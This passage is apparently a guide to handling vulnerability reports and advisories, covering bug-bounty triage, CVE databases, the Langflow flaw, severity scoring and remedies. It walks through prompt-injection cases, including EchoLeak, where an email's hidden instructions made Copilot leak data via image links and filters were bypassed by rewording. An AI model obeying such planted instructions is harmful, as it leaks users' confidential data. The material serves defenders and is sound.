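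Reputation is little help in judging unfamiliar reporters, which is where teams need it most. Stenberg says most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported anything to the project, often under pseudonyms, and a banned sender can open a new account. Reputation scores are more useful for fast-tracking reports from proven researchers. Shubham Shah, a respected researcher who co-founded the security firm Assetnote, told Help Net Security that he couldn't see himself continuing to report to certain programmes because they no longer distinguished him from someone without credibility. Counts of rejected reports don't include the reports that researchers like him stop sending.

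Caps are the crudest filter because they ignore a report's content. Bynario reached Apple's cap by finding many vulnerabilities. A fairer rule would count only a sender's unconfirmed reports and raise the limit each time one proves correct. Even then, a sender who has reached the limit needs a way to flag a new finding as more serious than those already in the queue.

Removing rewards takes no effort to administer, and curl continued to receive good reports afterwards. But curl is famous, so finding a flaw in it brings recognition that finding one in a small firm's product would not. Stenberg has said that money attracts experts who do this work full time and choose projects that pay. He rejected charging a fee for each report, partly because collecting money internationally is a burden and partly because some people with genuine findings would not pay.

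### Automated triage

HackerOne recommends using AI tools to sort reports, with people overseeing them. AI scans can produce more findings than a team can review by hand. In an example from the firm Contrast Security that Stenberg quotes in his talk, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at thirty minutes each would have cost $128,000 in staff time.

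HackerOne's statements to Help Net Security and Computer Weekly give no error rate for such tools. The curl scans are indirect evidence, because they test how well AI tools find flaws, not how well they triage reports. A triage tool that judged security consequences as the November scanner did would let most ordinary bugs through as vulnerabilities, so it would save the team little work. It might lose few genuine reports, but this is uncertain because the curl team had not yet analysed the 23 findings that the scanner labelled as ordinary bugs.

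A team can check how often its own tool rejects genuine reports by reading a random sample of what it rejects. If a sample of 50 contains no genuine reports, up to about 6% of all rejected reports could still be genuine, by the same arithmetic as for failed attempts. With 300 rejected reports a month, that could mean as many as 17 missed flaws, so the team should keep sampling after the first 50.

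Triage tools seem best suited to matching duplicates, checking that named functions exist and running supplied scripts in an isolated test system. They can attach the results for an analyst, who makes the decision. Reports about prompt injection need extra caution because they contain text written to take control of a model. A triage tool built on a language model might follow the hidden sentence in the garage's estimate when it reads the report. The tool should not be able to close reports, send messages or open other files.

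### How much of this applies to AI models

Nearly all these figures concern ordinary open-source software, whose code AI tools can scan to produce findings in bulk. Outsiders can't read a closed model's weights, and they have to pay for each attempt against it. They can still automate jailbreak attempts and submit every transcript that looks bad, so a model producer could also receive many reports. The curl figures don't predict how many would arrive or what share would be genuine.

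Checking whether a flaw exists may be easier to automate for a model than for software like curl. Checking a curl report can require someone who knows both C, curl's programming language, and the network protocol involved, while a junior analyst can run a hidden sentence 59 times and count the links. Duplicate reports are harder to identify for models. Curl's team can see that two reports point to the same line of code, but two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness or two separate ones. The model's team often won't know until it tests whether one fix stops both.

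Documentation is also less useful for judging reports about AI models than reports about conventional software. Curl's team could dismiss three of the Mythos findings because curl's manuals described the behaviour. Few developers can write down in advance how a model will respond to every document, so they can seldom dismiss a report on those grounds.

Scope rules written for ordinary software can also exclude real attacks on an AI system. GitHub asks for flaws that affect users "without requiring them to actively trust malicious content". That is reasonable for a program that users have to download and run. But a literal reading might exclude the garage's attack, because the customer chose to upload the estimate. A company that sells an AI assistant should state that it accepts reports of attacks hidden in documents a customer would normally submit.

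The software firm in the example is unlikely to face curl's problem, because it has no well-known open-source code to scan, it may offer no bounty, and a policyholder's complaint about a broken picture is probably not machine-written. The firm is more likely to make the mistake of trying the estimate five times, seeing nothing and closing the case. If an attack works one time in twenty, five attempts will all fail 77% of the time.

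## Which outside sources should feed an investigation?

An analyst who has read the image library's advisory will give less weight to five failed attempts. She knows that the software firm's display page loads pictures from any address, so the policyholder's broken picture could be a leak even though the estimate did nothing when she tried it. She therefore has good reason to make the other 54 attempts.

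Such a notice helps the firm only if someone there reads it and knows which products contain the library. To check for a flaw, the team needs a source that names the product and, preferably, the affected versions.

### Sources that name products

Most of these sources refer to the CVE catalogue. More than 500 organisations can create records in it, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), and many are software makers writing about their own products. NIST copies every record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds details to some. CISA's shorter Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. OSV, a database that Google started for open-source packages, imports advisories from GitHub and elsewhere. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a European database in May 2025.

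| Source | Who writes the entries | What an entry contains | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The product's maker or another authorised organisation | A number, a description and usually the affected versions | Sometimes days after the first advisory |
| NVD | NIST staff, starting from the CVE record | Product names in a standard form that scanners can search | Soon after the CVE record, but the details may never follow |
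| KEV catalogue | CISA staff | The product, the required action and a deadline for US federal agencies, but no version range | After CISA has evidence of attacks |
| GitHub advisory | A project's maintainers, with GitHub's staff reviewing many entries | The package, the affected versions and the fixed version | When the maintainers publish |
| OSV | Software that imports other databases | A list of affected package versions | Often within minutes of the original |
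| EU database | ENISA, mostly from other databases | A European number, the product and whether attackers are using the flaw | After the entries it draws on |
| CERT/CC note | CERT/CC staff | How one flaw affects several companies' products | By default, 45 days after first contact with the companies |
| Vendor bulletin | The product's maker | Versions, risky settings and the remedy | When the maker chooses |

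The vendor's bulletin may be the only source of detail on a closed product. For an open-source component, GitHub or OSV is usually quicker and easier for software to search.

### Sources that describe patterns

MITRE's ATLAS lists attack techniques and case studies, but not faulty product versions. The AI Incident Database holds news reports of harm that the public submits and editors review, while the OECD's monitor uses software to collect similar reports from the press. Some entries in the non-profit AI Vulnerability Database name a particular model, but many describe a general weakness, including bias and poor performance.

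A team can use these entries to decide what to look for, but can't check them against a list of installed software. ATLAS, for example, could prompt the software firm's analyst to read the text of the uploaded estimate as well as the customer's question. An incident report about another insurer's assistant could give her a reason to search her own logs for the same kind of link, but it wouldn't show that her assistant has the flaw.

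### Lists of components and statements that a product is safe

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. Build tools can produce one automatically, including the components that other components depend on. When the maintainers of an image library publish an advisory, a software firm can search its SBOMs for the library's name instead of asking each engineer.

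An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) adds models and data to the components listed in a software bill of materials (SBOM). For a model the firm runs itself, this would include the name, the hash of the weights, the model it was adapted from and the data used to adapt it. For a rented model, the firm can record only the provider, the version the service returned and the dates of use. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI models, but a supplier may leave most of them empty.

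An SBOM describes one product, so it won't reveal a separate server that a data scientist set up for an experiment. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) warns that companies often deploy AI workflow tools outside their usual security reviews. The firm also needs a record of what is running, which it can build from cloud accounts, container lists and network scans.

A product can contain a vulnerable component without being vulnerable itself. A supplier can use a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to label a product "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation" for a particular vulnerability. A "not affected" label should come with a reason, for example that the faulty code never runs. The CVE Program is piloting similar statements inside CVE records so that buyers could find them in one place.

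A VEX statement covers only the products it names. In March 2026, Red Hat, which sells business versions of open-source software, marked one product as not affected by a Langflow vulnerability. That statement did not cover copies of Langflow that customers' own staff had installed.

### The Langflow advisory of March 2026

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Its users can make a workflow public so that visitors can run it without logging in. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33017, let a visitor send the server a replacement workflow containing any Python code, which the server would run. An attacker could then read the passwords and API keys stored on the server.

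| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | GitHub publishes the advisory |
| 18 March, 16:04 | An attacker tries the flaw on one of Sysdig's decoy servers |
| 20 March, 04:52 | GitHub publishes the CVE record, and NVD lists it 24 minutes later |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to KEV, with a deadline of 8 April |
| 26 March | Researchers at the security firm JFrog report that the supposed fix doesn't work |
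| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9, which contains the fix |

A team that waited for the CVE record would have heard of the flaw about 37 hours after the first recorded attack, and one that waited for CISA would have heard about a week after the attack. OSV's copy of the advisory has a modification time eleven minutes after GitHub published the original. Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks, and its data comes from decoys set up to attract them, so the data can't show how many real servers attackers broke into. It is good evidence that attackers could act on the advisory within a day, before Sysdig knew of any public proof of concept.

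Suppose the insurer's software firm was running a Langflow 1.8.1 server on the internet to show the insurer a prototype. The firm's analyst could work through the advisory in five steps.

1. **Match the version.** OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) listed every release up to and including 1.8.1 as affected. The assistant's SBOM doesn't mention Langflow, but the firm's list of cloud machines shows the prototype.
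2. **Check that an attacker can reach the faulty function.** The advisory requires a public workflow and its identifier. The analyst finds no public workflows, but she can't stop there. Langflow's default settings log visitors in automatically, so an attacker could create a public workflow first. The server uses those settings and anyone on the internet can reach it, which makes it exposed.
3. **Search past logs.** She looks for requests to the address that runs public workflows, then for commands the Langflow process started, reads of password files and connections to unfamiliar servers. She searches back to the day the firm installed the server, because the flaw is older than the advisory.
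4. **Patch or isolate.** No fixed release exists yet, so she takes the prototype offline. She also has colleagues replace its API keys and database passwords, because a later patch wouldn't stop someone using stolen ones.
5. **Record the result.** She writes down the version, the exposure, the period she searched, any missing logs and the action taken. The entry should read "offline, no fixed version available", with a date for the next check, so that nobody takes it for a finished repair.

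The third step is the least certain. Ordinary visitors to a public workflow use the same URL as an attacker, and web server logs often leave out the content of a request. A request followed within seconds by a connection to an unknown server would be much stronger evidence. Sysdig published the six IP addresses from which it recorded attacks in the first 48 hours, but searching only for those would miss attackers using other addresses.

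Isolating a system also disrupts the people who use it. Taking down a prototype may only inconvenience a salesperson, but a company that runs its claims service on Langflow might prefer to keep the service running behind a login page, with the faulty function blocked. Sysdig recommends restricting access this way when there is no patch.

A team may also need to reopen an old entry. In August, CISA added another Langflow vulnerability to its list, and Field Effect (2026), a security company, warned that a chain of flaws affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. A team that had moved to 1.9.0 in April and closed the matter would have had to upgrade again.

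### Version 1.8.2

The version check would have gone wrong if the firm had been running Langflow 1.8.2. The release notes mentioned a fix for the flaw, and both NVD and GitHub's database treated that version as safe. But the maintainers' advisory gave 1.9.0, which didn't yet exist, as the first fixed version.

The contradiction led Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, to look for the fix in the changes made for 1.8.2, but they couldn't find one. They ran the public proof of concept against two official copies of 1.8.2, one from the Python package index and the other a Docker container. It worked on both but failed on a development build of 1.9.0. The maintainers confirmed the result, and GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026) shows that GitHub's advisory changed the same day.

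Some of the wrong information remained in November, when GCVE (2026), a database that combines several sources and is separate from the EU's official one, still showed conflicting version ranges. In its copy, the CVE record lists every version before 1.9.0 as affected, but NVD's searchable product range ends before 1.8.2. CISA's addition to the same record links to the 1.8.2 release notes and labels them a patch. The change history at NVD (2026) contains another range, which includes 1.8.2. A scanner that relied on the narrower range would mark a company's installation of 1.8.2 as safe.

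The vendor's announcement wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Langflow (2026) highlighted an AI assistant and other new features in its post introducing version 1.9, but did not mention the vulnerability. For a serious flaw in an exposed system, a team should therefore test the fix on an isolated copy, as Engelberg and Ouzan did. This testing takes longer than reading a version number, so few teams could do it for every advisory.

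### How advisories and local evidence support each other

Suppose the insurer tells the software firm on 19 March that the prototype was slow the night before. This report is weak on its own, because servers are slow for many reasons. But the advisory names the software and version on that server and describes how an outsider could run commands on it, so an attack is technically possible and the analyst has specific traces to look for. This makes the report credible enough to investigate, although the most likely explanation may still be an overloaded machine.

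Local evidence can also confirm an advisory before the official lists do. If the Langflow process contacted an unknown server on the night of 18 March, the firm would have reason to suspect an attack a week before CISA listed the flaw. If the firm also found a password file in the data that left the machine, it would no longer need CISA's confirmation. It could then help other users by warning the maintainers and CISA that attackers were using the flaw.

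Several sources can repeat the same mistake, so the analyst should check where each one got its information. When NVD, a vendor's scanner and a news article all list the same fixed version, all three may have copied it from the original advisory. This made the claim about 1.8.2 look better supported than it was. A test on a real copy of the software, or a report from someone who watched an attack, is stronger evidence than another database entry.

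A flaw's absence from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is weak evidence that it is safe to leave. The Stack (2026) reported that another Langflow vulnerability was still missing from KEV a week after the first reports of attacks.

### Flaws in hosted models

A customer who searched all these databases could still miss a serious flaw in a hosted model. When a laboratory fixes a flaw by changing a filter or retraining the model on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the laboratory may see no need for a CVE record. Customers may still need to know about the flaw, because someone could have used it against them before the fix, and the logs that would show this may last only thirty days.

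The CVE Program doesn't exclude AI. Since 2024, the program has told the organisations that create records not to decide whether a flaw qualifies based on the type of technology alone, and its rules mention both AI and cloud services. The rules encourage creating a record when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. But they leave much to judgement, and a large developer often makes the first decision about its own products.

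Microsoft has shown that vulnerability records can work for hosted AI. In June 2025 it published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw that researchers had named EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, leak a user's data. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers, so customers had nothing to install, but the record gave them a number to cite and a reason to check their logs.

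Other AI flaws are harder to describe in a CVE record. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear may break the developer's policy without exposing data or disrupting the service. Even a clear security flaw may have no stable version number, because the developer can change the model, system prompt or filters on different days. The garage's attack would probably qualify for a CVE record because it exposes customers' data. It might warrant two, one for the image library and one for the assistant that displays unchecked replies. The laboratory would probably decide first whether the model needs a third.

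### The disputed record for Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many computers. In its usual setup, anyone who could reach its job service could run code on those computers without a password. CVE-2023-48022 describes this as a vulnerability, but Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed the record because it instructs users in its documentation to run Ray only on a strictly controlled network.

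Both sides agreed on what the software did but disagreed about who had to protect it. Anyscale's position is reasonable for a laboratory whose cluster is cut off from the internet, but many users had not followed the instructions. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray servers for about seven months. It argued that the disputed status had helped hide the problem, since some scanning tools leave out disputed records.

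A team should therefore treat "disputed" as a reason to read the record. For Ray, the team should check whether anyone outside the controlled network can reach the job service. If so, the owner has a problem even if the entry is disputed. Otherwise, the risk is much lower, though an intruder already inside the network could still use the service.

### Why NVD leaves some entries unfinished

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every CVE record because submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024.

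SC Media reports that NIST now prioritises flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue, flaws in software the federal government uses and flaws in software classed as critical. NIST aims to process KEV entries within one business day. It moved backlogged records from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that created the record has already provided one.

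Langflow would qualify because CISA listed it. The image library in the insurer's case might meet none of the three criteria. NVD would still list the library's record, but perhaps without the product name that a scanner searches for, so the scanner would miss it. The software firm could email NIST for the details, but checking OSV would probably be quicker.

CISA (2026) also changed its requirements for federal agencies on 10 June, with a directive that combines two earlier ones, including the one behind Langflow's two-week deadline. Agencies now have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and must also check for signs of a break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. They can put off patching minor flaws, sometimes until the system's next major upgrade.

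A three-day deadline from Langflow's listing would have ended on 28 March, more than two weeks before the fixed release, so an agency would have had to isolate or remove the software. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but the check for a break-in that it requires is worth copying, because attackers may have stolen a company's keys on day one, before it patched on day three.

### The forecast for 2026

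FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes a yearly forecast of new CVE records. Its February estimate had a median of 59,427 and a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). In May, Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) put the year's total at 65,632.

Gamblin calls this a 50% increase because he compares it with an earlier figure of 43,757. Compared with the median SecureWorld reported, the increase is only about 10%, and the new total is well inside FIRST's original range. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeats the finding that records were running 46% above forecast. The number of records is growing fast, but how surprising that is depends on which starting figure is right.

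Much of the growth comes from cataloguing older flaws. GitHub published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly because it was giving CVE numbers to advisories that had never had them. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns numbers when nobody else has, went from 26 records to 837. Their combined increase of 4,339 records equals about two-thirds of the 6,420 records by which the total exceeded Gamblin's baseline. Other causes, including AI tools, account for a substantial part of the growth, though Gamblin puts the flaws AI tools discovered at less than 1% of the total.

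Gamblin also estimated how many of the new records need quick action. He counted a flaw as "actionable" if CISA had listed it or if EPSS, a statistical model, put the chance of attackers using it above 10%. Only 69 of the 10,800 records he expected from GitHub and VulnCheck between May and December would qualify, or about two a week.

A company that used this finding to justify ignoring most GitHub records would have missed the Langflow flaw, whose record came from GitHub. CISA didn't add the flaw until five days after that record appeared, when attacks had been under way for a week. The company's own software inventory is a better first filter. The software firm can ignore thousands of records about software it doesn't use, then read the few that remain without waiting for a high score.

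### Private sharing

Companies also exchange warnings that never reach a public database. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. This could help with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and is too dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't see what the members share or how quickly they act on it. A small software firm outside the forum gets these warnings only if its model supplier passes them on.

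More companies can use CISA's AI playbook, from January 2025. It explains how AI developers, suppliers and users can voluntarily send the agency information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and mark how widely CISA may share it. The playbook relies partly on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information. That law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily, so a company should have its lawyers check that the law is in force before relying on it.

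The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, where members receive warnings and compare attacks. The AI centre is still being planned, and the Action Plan gave no opening date or membership rules. For now, a regional insurer could join the financial industry's centre, which accepts insurers, though its warnings may cover stolen passwords and fraud better than hidden sentences in repair estimates.

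## What happens once a flaw is confirmed?

Suppose the software firm's analyst makes her 59 attempts and three of the replies contain a link to the garage's domain. This confirms the flaw, and the firm now has to decide how quickly to act, what to change and whom to tell. It probably has other confirmed flaws waiting, so it needs a way to rank them.

### What a CVSS score measures

The most common ranking is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains. It rates severity from 0 to 10. For the base score in version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions. Four concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account and whether anyone else has to take part. The fifth, called scope, is whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component. The last three are how much confidentiality,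 integrity and availability the victim loses. A score of 9.0 or more counts as critical, and 7.0 to 8.9 as high.

The base score leaves out how likely an attack is, and two competent analysts can disagree about it. For EchoLeak, the data leak through Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's score was 9.3 and NIST's was 7.5, according to the CVE record that GCVE (2025) reproduces. They agreed on six of the eight answers, including all four about ease of attack, which give

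8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

NIST counted only a high loss of confidentiality, which adds 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60 and brings the total to 7.48. CVSS rounds this up to 7.5. Microsoft also counted a low loss of integrity and judged that the damage extended to another component, which CVSS calls a scope change. Together, these raise the impact to 4.72. The formula also multiplies the total by 1.08 for a scope change, which gives 9.3. The scope change alone accounts for 1.1 points of the gap between the two scores.

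Scope is hard to judge for an assistant whose job is to read other systems' data. Both organisations also said nobody else had to take part, which is debatable because the attack worked only when an employee asked Copilot a question. Counting that as participation would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2. CVSS has no field for a success rate, so an attack that works one time in twenty can score the same as one that always works.

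### How SSVC turns answers into an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC developed, produces a decision instead of a number. The version for organisations that run software is based on four factors: whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attack can be automated, and how much harm it would do. Each combination leads to one of four actions: defer, fix at the next scheduled update, fix sooner, or fix immediately. A Langflow server open to the internet is more exposed than one behind a login page, so restricting access to it can make the repair less urgent.

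CISA's version replaces exposure with technical impact, meaning how much control or information an attacker gains. CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions for many CVE records. Each organisation answers the fourth question, which is how much its essential work and the public's well-being depend on the product. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds close monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner, with managers involved, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved.

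| Flaw | Used by attackers | Can be automated | Technical impact | Low effect | Medium effect | High effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | No | Yes | Total | Track | Track | Attend |
| A Copilot flaw of January 2026 | No | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| EchoLeak, if attackers had used it | Yes | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |
| The garage's attack | Yes | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |

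For a company with a medium dependence on Copilot, EchoLeak was "critical" under Microsoft's CVSS score but only "Track" under SSVC, because nobody knew of any attacks. The answers in the second row come from CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307 (GCVE-0-2026-24307)* (2026). Both flaws have a CVSS score of 9.3, but a company that depends heavily on Copilot would treat CVE-2026-24307 as less urgent than EchoLeak because an attack is harder to automate.

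SSVC answers can change too. CISA recorded EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial" on the day of disclosure, according to Genevois Informatique's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), but had changed it to "total" by 14 June. In this case, both answers lead to the same actions.

The result in the last row, which uses plausible answers for the hypothetical case, would be bad advice for the software firm. The attacker can't automate the step in which a customer uploads an estimate, and each successful attack exposes one customer's details, so the tree ends in "Track" even though the garage is already stealing data. A ranking helps the firm decide which flaws to fix first, but once customers are losing bank details, it has to stop the incident whatever the flaw's rank.

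### Microsoft's severity scale for AI

Neither system was designed for language models, so Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its own severity rules so that researchers and its engineers could discuss a report in the same terms. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do, and a leak mostly by how confidential the data is.

| Flaw | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
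| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or acts for that user | The victim need not click anything | Critical |
| The same | The victim must do something | Important |
| Prompt injection that only changes the output | Any | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Reconstruction of records from training data | Confidential data | Important |
| The same | General data | Moderate |
| Extraction of another user's input | Confidential input | Important |
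| Extraction of the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |
| Copying the model | Confidential model | Critical |

The garage's attack would probably rate "Important", since a customer has to upload the estimate. Some of the scale's ratings are odd. Taking another user's confidential text can be "Critical" if a hidden instruction leaks it without a click, but "Important" if the attacker extracts it by questioning the model. Copying a confidential model also outranks extracting a user's confidential input. Leaving system prompts out of scope makes sense only if they contain no passwords or customer details. A system producer should check this before adopting the same rule.

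Other scales are less precise. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, rates prompt injection anywhere from low to high. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) kept the same criteria for deciding when a flaw needs a fix, though it expected to release more urgent updates.

### EchoLeak from report to publication

Aim Security, an AI security start-up, found the flaw in January 2025 after studying how Copilot worked for about three months, according to co-founder Adir Gruss in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). An outsider could email an employee instructions written for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could follow those instructions and leak confidential data through an image link, as in the garage's attack.

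EchoLeak was severe because the attacker needed no account, the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, and the exposed data could be anything in Copilot's context, including files and chat messages. The attack did depend on Copilot picking the attacker's email out of a full mailbox, which might have happened rarely. Ravia, who worked on the discovery, reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that Aim got Copilot to retrieve the email for questions on various subjects by covering many topics in one long message, but gives no success rate.

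| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the CVE number |
| April | Microsoft tries a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems and deploys a fix on its servers |
| 11 June, 12:00 UTC | *Fortune* publishes the story |
| 11 June, 13:22 UTC | Microsoft publishes the CVE record |

Reddy and Gujral (2025) date the fix to May in *EchoLeak*, using a timeline they compiled from public sources. Gruss counted five months in all, which he called "on the (very) high side". He blamed the novelty of the flaw, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

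According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found a Copilot leak in February 2024 that began with an email and required a click, and Microsoft fixed it that July. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, a flaw that let an email make ChatGPT's research agent send out a user's mail, more quickly. It received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). ShadowLeak's requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computers and network might have had no trace of the leak.

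Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed EchoLeak before any customers were affected, but did not explain how it had checked. An acquirer couldn't easily check for itself. The CVE record has no version number, describes the flaw in one sentence and carries a tag for services that run only on the vendor's machines. At least three later flaws have records with the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability": the January 2026 flaw in the table above, the one in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and the one in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). A security team should therefore refer to these flaws by CVE number.

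Automated rankings also account poorly for this kind of fix. In November 2026, EPSS still gave a 7.2% chance that attackers would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of all flaws, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier.

### Choosing a remedy

Once a system producer knows how urgent the flaw is, it can usually respond in several ways. The times below are rough estimates for a hosted assistant.

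| Remedy | Time | Main cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a tool or permission | Hours | Users lose a feature | As long as the restriction stays, however the attacker words the attack |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | False alarms and some computing | Until someone finds a wording that passes |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes, plus testing | Side effects on other answers | Often not long, since the model may still follow the attacker |
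| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Computing, staff time and new tests | Longer, but with no guarantee against new attacks |
| Roll back | Minutes to hours, if the old version still exists | Recent improvements, including other fixes | Until the next release, and only if the old version lacks the flaw |
| Withdraw the service | Minutes | The whole service | Until it returns |

EchoLeak is a good argument against relying on filters alone. Copilot had one filter for injected instructions and another for outside links. According to Ravia, Aim got past the first by writing the email as though its instructions were for the human recipient, and past the second by writing links in a less common format.

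Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance had a similar experience with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft rated the leak they found critical and fixed it within two months. Their tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised their particular attack, and the researchers doubted that it made the agents safe.

Restrictions last longer because they don't depend on recognising an attack. Amazon dealt with a leak in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links. Reddy and Gujral propose separating external emails from a company's internal documents, and report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some situations. They concede that Copilot might then miss relevant information. A claims assistant that couldn't read outside documents would be useless, so the software firm has to restrict what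 the assistant can do after reading them.

On the first afternoon, the firm can stop its display page from loading images from outside addresses. That ends the automatic leak, but the assistant will still follow the garage's instructions, which could ask for a clickable link instead. The firm should therefore remove links to unfamiliar domains too. Over the next week, it could convert each estimate into a picture and extract the text from that, so that the model receives only what a person could see. This would remove white text but introduce some reading errors, and an instruction in ordinary black print would still reach the model.

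Gruss thinks the lasting fix is a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, either in the model or in the software around it. Until then, similar leaks will probably keep occurring. Varonis, a data security company, found another in Copilot that began with a crafted web address, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

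### When to stop or roll back a model

Task RV.2.2 of NIST's profile covers this choice, and Booth and colleagues give it their highest priority rating. They recommend weighing the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and having criteria and a process for deciding when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version and its components. They also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue the work by other means.

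They don't offer any criteria, so each organisation has to write its own. The software firm and the insurer might agree on these:

- Switch the assistant off if customer data is leaving and nobody can block the route within an hour.
- Roll back if a new version fails security tests that the previous one passed, and the previous one has no serious open flaw.
- Keep the assistant running with fewer tools if the flaw needs a tool that customers can do without.
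- Restart only after someone who didn't build the fix has tested it.

The agreement should also name a person who can stop the service at night without asking a manager, since the hour could otherwise be spent on phone calls. At the insurer, "other means" might be a web form and extra call-centre staff. Someone should test this arrangement before an emergency, because a call centre that has lost half its staff since the assistant was introduced may not cope.

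A rollback should restore every component that affects the assistant's behaviour, including the model, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and the documents it searches. Nobody has tested last month's model with this week's prompt, so the firm should save the whole set with each release. If it rents the model, it also needs to know how long the laboratory will keep the old version available.

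### Testing the fix and finding the cause

Retesting with the garage's original file will show only whether the fix stops that file. The firm needs to test variants that change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the language, the hiding place, the file type or the route by which data leaves. Microsoft, for example, found further problems around the EchoLeak flaw a month after its first attempt to fix it.

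Suppose the firm writes 30 variants, tries each 20 times and sees no success. After 600 failures, their average success rate is probably below 0.5%. But the firm has tried only 30 variants, so by the same reasoning up to about 10% of similar ones could still work, perhaps on every attempt. After the first few dozen attempts, the firm will learn more by writing new variants than by repeating old ones.

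The engineers who build the filter shouldn't see all the variants, or they may block only the ones they saw. The test should also include a few hundred harmless estimates, because a filter that rejects every document would pass a test made up only of attacks. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever developers retrain a model or add a data source. The firm can do this by adding the variants to its regular test set. It should also run these tests after any model update it didn't request.

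Under RV.3, the profile's last group of tasks, developers should find the flaw's root cause, look for patterns across flaws, search for similar flaws elsewhere in the software, and change how they work if that would prevent a repeat. For an AI model, Booth and colleagues add that being able to review the training data afterwards can help.

Such a review should look beyond "the model obeyed hidden text" for a cause the firm can fix, since the firm can't change the model. Reviewers could ask why the display page treated the model's reply as safe. They might find that engineers wrote the page before the assistant could read customers' files, and that nobody reviewed it when that changed. The firm could then require a security review of everything the assistant can do whenever it gains a new source of outside text. It would also have reason to check the claims handlers' email agent, which reads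 outside text and can send messages.

### Who must be told

Several laws now require reports to the authorities, and they differ in what starts the clock.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14, since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | A vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, and a final report 14 days after a remedy is available |
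| The same | The same | A severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 and 72 hours, then a final report within a month of the 72-hour notice |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
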